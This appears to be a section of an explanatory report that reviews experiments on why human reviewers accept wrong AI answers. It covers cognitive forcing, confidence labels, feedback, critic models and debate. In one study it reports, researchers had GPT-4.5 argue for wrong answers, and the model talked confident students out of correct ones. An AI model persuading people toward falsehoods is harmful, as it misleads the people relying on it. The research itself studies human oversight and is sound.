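Reviewers accept wrong answers for several reasons, and each proposed remedy targets one of them. A reviewer may hardly think about the case, or she may trust the model too much in general. She may not know which answers the model assigns low confidence, or how often it has been wrong. Or she may miss the mistake unless someone points it out.

As with the sources and dual explanations tested on lay readers, the important measures are how many wrong answers people reject and how many right ones they also reject. The extra time they spend matters too.

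### Making people think first

Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt a hasty diagnosis, an approach known as *cognitive forcing*. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to decisions made with AI. They suspected that people decide whether to follow an AI based on a general view of its competence, instead of assessing each explanation.

The study's 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In two ordinary designs, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In three forcing designs, participants saw them only after answering alone, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button, depending on the design. The table shows how well participants identified the ingredient.

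| | No AI (%) | Ordinary designs (%) | Forcing designs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: followed the AI | – | 64 | 48 |
| AI wrong: picked the right ingredient | 49 | 8 | 27 |
| All questions: picked the right ingredient | 42 | 56 | 57 |

Forcing more than tripled the share of the AI's mistakes that people corrected, though people without any AI still did much better on those questions. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so a 19-point gain there should have raised overall accuracy by nearly 5 points, but it rose by only one. Forcing must therefore have made people less accurate when the AI was right, by rough arithmetic from about 72% to 67%. At those rates, forcing improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five.

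Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mainly helped people who enjoy demanding thought, but this gap appeared only on the harder task of finding both the right ingredient and its best replacement. At spotting the right ingredient alone, those people and everyone else improved by similar amounts. People who liked and trusted a design more also tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong, so a foundation that lets its staff vote on the review screen may end up with the one that helps them catch the fewest mistakes.

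*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) later tested lighter interventions, giving 400 people advice from GPT-4o on two law school entrance exam questions and on the number of beans in two jars. Everyone answered alone first, then saw either ordinary advice with reasons or one of three altered versions. The table covers the law school questions and counts only cases where the advice contradicted the person's first answer.

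| Form of the advice | Right advice followed (%) | Wrong advice followed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66 | 56 |
| With a reminder to verify it | 71 | 44 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52 | 38 |
| Reasons only, answer left for the reader to infer | 58 | 37 |

All three versions made people follow wrong advice less often, although the reminder's effect was only borderline significant. Highlighting and leaving out the answer both seem to have made people follow right advice less often too. Bo and colleagues measure appropriate reliance by dividing the first column by the second, and only the reminder raised this ratio significantly (*p* = 0.04). That result was one of twelve comparisons on the ratio and rests on two questions, so it may be a fluke. None of the versions detectably changed how many questions people got right in the end.

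In the bean-jar task, friction made people ignore helpful advice more often. When they had to do the last step of the calculation themselves, they made some use of helpful advice in 67% of cases instead of 91%, and of unhelpful advice in 57% instead of 85%. They also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to their time on the first answer. A reminder to verify adds almost no work by comparison, but Bo and colleagues expect people to stop noticing it after a while.

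### Matching the explanation to the reviewer's trust

Forcing treats every reviewer alike, although some already reject the AI's answers too often. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason changed the explanation according to how much the person trusted the AI at that moment. They gave each lay participant 30 science questions and each doctor 30 synthetic patient cases. For each problem, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and answered again. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

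If the rating fell below 5, the next answer included a few sentences supporting it. If the rating rose above 8, the next answer included one or two reasons it might be wrong. The doctors' behavior without explanations gives this idea some support. They accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower, and they rejected 68% of right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

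The abstract reports a reduction of up to 38% in inappropriate reliance. Inappropriate reliance is the share of right AI answers that people rejected plus the share of wrong ones they adopted, counting only cases where they had first disagreed with the AI. The reduction is for people who received supporting explanations, relative to people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence. The 38% figure applies only to moments of low trust and is the best result from three settings, the least favourable of which showed a 9% reduction. The text doesn't specify whether these figures are percentage points or proportional reductions.

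A follow-up used a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 30 people in each group. When trust was low, people rejected 44% of the model's right answers with the adaptive explanations, compared with 65% without them. When trust was high, they adopted 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 56%. Accuracy across these low-trust and high-trust moments was 68% with the explanations and 58% without.

These comparisons probably overstate the method's benefit. Explanations can change people's trust, so the people who report low trust in one group may differ from those who report it in the other. Comparing all the cases avoids this problem, and the counterarguments produced smaller gains in that comparison. Still, the timing seems to matter. The doctors became less accurate when the AI supported every answer with an explanation.

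Making people wait 10 seconds before deciding reduced their overreliance on the AI when their trust in it was high. Telling distrustful people that the AI was "thinking" for 10 seconds didn't help them.

The main obstacle is finding out how much someone trusts the model. Srinivasan and Thomason asked people to rate their trust after every problem. They also tried to infer trust from signs such as the AI's accuracy on the last five problems, but the best of five methods correlated at only 0.51 with people's own ratings. High trust can also be justified. If the foundation's model were right 98% of the time, an officer who trusted it completely would gain little from a steady supply of counterarguments.

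### Showing how sure the model is

A confidence score is meant to show reviewers which answers to doubt, rather than make them more doubtful in general. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested what happens when the score is misleading. Their 184 participants solved 20 logic puzzles alone and then saw advice from a simulated AI that was right on half the puzzles. Each piece of advice had a high, medium or low confidence label.

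The AI's confidence label was well calibrated on eight puzzles, where right advice came with high confidence or wrong advice with low confidence. It was miscalibrated on seven, where right advice came with low confidence or wrong advice with high confidence, and the AI was moderately confident on five. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after well-calibrated advice and by 2 points after miscalibrated advice.

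People evidently paid close attention to the confidence labels. The published odds imply that people whose first answer was right followed wrong advice about a third of the time when it was labeled high confidence, and about one time in eight when it was labeled low confidence. The labels had a larger effect on right advice. Among people whose first answer was wrong, nearly two thirds accepted the right answer when the AI's confidence was high, but only about one in seven did when it was low.

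A gain of 20 points is more than an organisation should expect. On the well-calibrated puzzles, the label separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, which no real model's confidence does. Fregosi and colleagues also had no group without labels, so the experiment can't show whether displaying confidence is better than hiding it. Everyone saw the same puzzles with the same labels, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles.

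The result suggests that, before displaying any score, an organisation could check whether its model is right more often when its reported confidence is high than when it is low. If the foundation's model fails this check, the label will steer staff towards some of its mistakes and away from many of its right answers.

### Telling reviewers when the model was wrong

People can also learn from experience how far to trust a model, provided they find out when it was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could learn this without being told when the model was wrong. In the largest experiment it reports in detail, 420 students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then received advice on five of them. About half discussed the questions with GPT-4.5, and the rest saw only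 a one-line hint.

The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it defended either the right answer every time or the wrong answer every time. In the fifth, it always argued against a right answer that the student had given with high confidence, 95% on average. The table shows how often it talked students out of that answer.

| | Model right four times before (%) | Model wrong four times before (%) |
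|---|---|---|
| Students learned the right answer each time | 67 | 21 |
| Students did not learn it | 38 | 48 |

Without feedback, the model was no less persuasive after giving only bad advice (the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance). With feedback, students became much harder to mislead, but they could still be misled, and the effect depended on the questions. In an earlier experiment that ended with a question the students were unsure about, a model that had just been wrong four times still persuaded 61% of them.

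The top row also shows a drawback of feedback. Students who had seen the model proved right four times gave up a correct answer 67% of the time, compared with 38% for those who had never learned its record. Each group had between 39 and 61 students, so a gap that wide is unlikely to be chance. Students learned from feedback how good the model had been so far, which is useful when the model is bad but gives people a reason to accept a good model's next mistake. Feedback helps people decide how often to follow a model, but it helps much less with spotting a particular wrong answer.

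Four conversations are also a short track record, and people in most workplaces don't learn the right answer within minutes. The foundation will eventually learn how the charities it funded have done, but never what the rejected ones would have achieved, so its staff get no feedback on wrong rejections. It could provide some by mixing in old applications on which several experienced officers had agreed, then telling staff how they and the model had done.

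### Offering more than one kind of explanation

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Jingyi Sun's doctoral thesis at the University of Copenhagen, argues that no single form of explanation suits every task. It proposes ways to combine the strengths of different forms, such as using highlighted words to guide a written explanation so that it stays closer to what the model relied on.

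There is a good case for choosing an explanation's form to suit the task, and combining forms may make the explanation more faithful. But a reviewer who receives several forms won't necessarily catch more mistakes. Each one takes time to read, and if the model is mistaken, its explanations may all repeat the same mistake.

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that breaks a model's answers about scientific papers into separate claims and matches each to evidence in the papers. It also marks unsupported claims and points from the papers that the answer left out. In an experiment with 26 researchers, the interface significantly lowered their trust in the model compared with ordinary citations, but they kept about as much of the model's text when they edited it. They liked the detail but found the interface cluttered, and they were short of time. An experiment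 this small could have missed a modest change, but it suggests that reviewers may approve an answer even when they doubt it.

### Having a second model criticise the answer

A second model, the critic, can also do some of the checking. It reads the first model's output and lists possible faults, and the reviewer decides whether each one is real. This can help even if the critic is too unreliable to judge the output alone, because the reviewer may recognise a fault she would not have found herself.

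Whether it does help depends on how often the critic is right and on how well the reviewer can tell. Suppose a share *π* of its objections identify answers that are really wrong. Let *s* be the share of those objections that lead the reviewer to correct a decision, and *t* the share of mistaken objections that lead her to spoil one. For each objection, the number of correct decisions changes by

*πs* − (1 − *π*)*t*.

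A reviewer who can't tell valid objections from invalid ones is equally likely to act on either (*s* = *t*), so the objections improve her accuracy only if more than half of them are valid. If she is twice as likely to act on a valid objection as on an invalid one, more than a third need to be valid.

In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026), a company that makes video advertisements with AI reports figures from real reviews. Critics checked each scene against catalogue photographs of the product, and reviewers accepted or rejected each finding. On the same 60 advertisements, reviewers marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes when they saw the critics' findings and in 26% when they didn't. One person who reviewed the advertisements both ways marked 57% of scenes with the findings and 19% without them.

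Those extra marks could be real faults, or reviewers may have trusted the critic too much. Reviewers accepted 75% of its findings about the product, but only 46% of such findings were right on a separate set of 120 scenes, which people had labelled without seeing the critic's findings. Agarwaal and colleagues point out that the reviewed advertisements may have had more faults, which would make more of the critic's findings right.

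Their figures allow a rough check. On the separate set, the critic flagged about 26 of 29 faulty scenes and about a third of the sound ones. In the main review, it flagged 70% of the scenes. If its error rates were the same there, about 65% of those scenes were faulty, which is close to the share that reviewers marked with its help. Unaided reviewers would then have missed more than half of the faults. But if the critic was more likely to flag sound scenes in these advertisements than in the separate set, many of the extra marks were mistakes. Only independent labels for the reviewed scenes could show which explanation is right.

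The reviewers rejected 153 of the 187 findings from another critic, which checked for mispronounced words, so they weren't just agreeing with everything. The median review took 4.1 minutes with the findings and 2.9 without. The extra time alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because reviewers who spent at least 4.1 minutes without the findings still marked only 35% of scenes.

A critic becomes less useful as the first model improves. Suppose the foundation had a critic with the same error rates, and the foundation's model got 20 of every 100 applications wrong. The critic would flag 18 of the wrong answers and about 26 of the right ones. If the model got only 2 wrong, the critic would probably flag both, along with about 32 right answers. The officer would have to dismiss 16 false alarms for each real error, and would probably soon stop reading the flags. A stricter critic would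 raise fewer false alarms but miss more errors. At a stricter setting, 71% of the product critic's findings were right, but it caught only 15 of the 29 faulty scenes.

Critics can do much better than this on some tasks. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. The top-rated human reviewer's criticisms were correct 92.3% of the time. The three AI reviewers' criticisms were correct 6 to 10 percentage points less often, but the AI reviewers raised more significant issues.

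Giving reviewers the same AI critic may also make them less independent. In a tiny trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique of a paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. Its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are very weak evidence, but if a shared critic makes reviewers' views more alike, adding a second human reviewer protects against mistakes less than it appears to.

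### Having two models argue

In *debate*, two copies of a model defend opposite answers and a person decides which answer is right. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, on the theory that defending a lie is harder than exposing one. Debate adds to a dual explanation by letting each side answer the other's points.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) describe mixed early results for debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about a text they couldn't read in full. In 2023 and 2024, debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly.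 The foundation's case is closest to the last one, since the officer has the whole application.

Two newer experiments are more encouraging. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptical. Two copies of GPT-4o argued over three rounds, citing sources, and the participants could question them. Accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debate to 70.1% after it. With a single adviser, which argued for the right answer about half the time, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

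An adviser who is wrong half the time is a weak opponent, though. Combining the published results, people ended up right in about 84% of cases when the single adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If the adviser is right with probability *q*, their accuracy would be

0.84*q* + 0.37(1 − *q*),

which exceeds the 70% achieved with debate once *q* is above about 0.7. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right 80% of the time, they would do better with its one-sided argument, at about 75%, and better still by accepting all its answers.

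Debate would still catch more of that model's mistakes. If people judge debates equally well whichever side the model favours, they would correct about 70% of its wrong answers instead of 37%, but they would also reject about 30% of its right answers instead of 16%. Debate therefore suits only cases where accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one. It is also slow, taking about 11 minutes per claim.

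Carro and colleagues had a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, debate little-known scientific and technological developments. They chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028), while a single adviser, again assigned each side equally often, left it at about 50%. This is evidence that debate can correct people who start out wrong, but guessing would score 50%. The two groups' final scores also differed by only about 9 points, which could be chance with fewer than 100 people in each group.

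Combining several people's verdicts helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped participants and weighted each vote by the voter's confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further. An individual's confidence also helped predict whether their verdict was right. Among participants who judged debates on the topic they were later asked about, 61% of verdicts were right, compared with 74% among those who said they were at least 75% sure. An organisation could use reviewers' confidence to decide which cases need another reviewer, though asking several people to read every debate would cost far more than having one officer read the application carefully.
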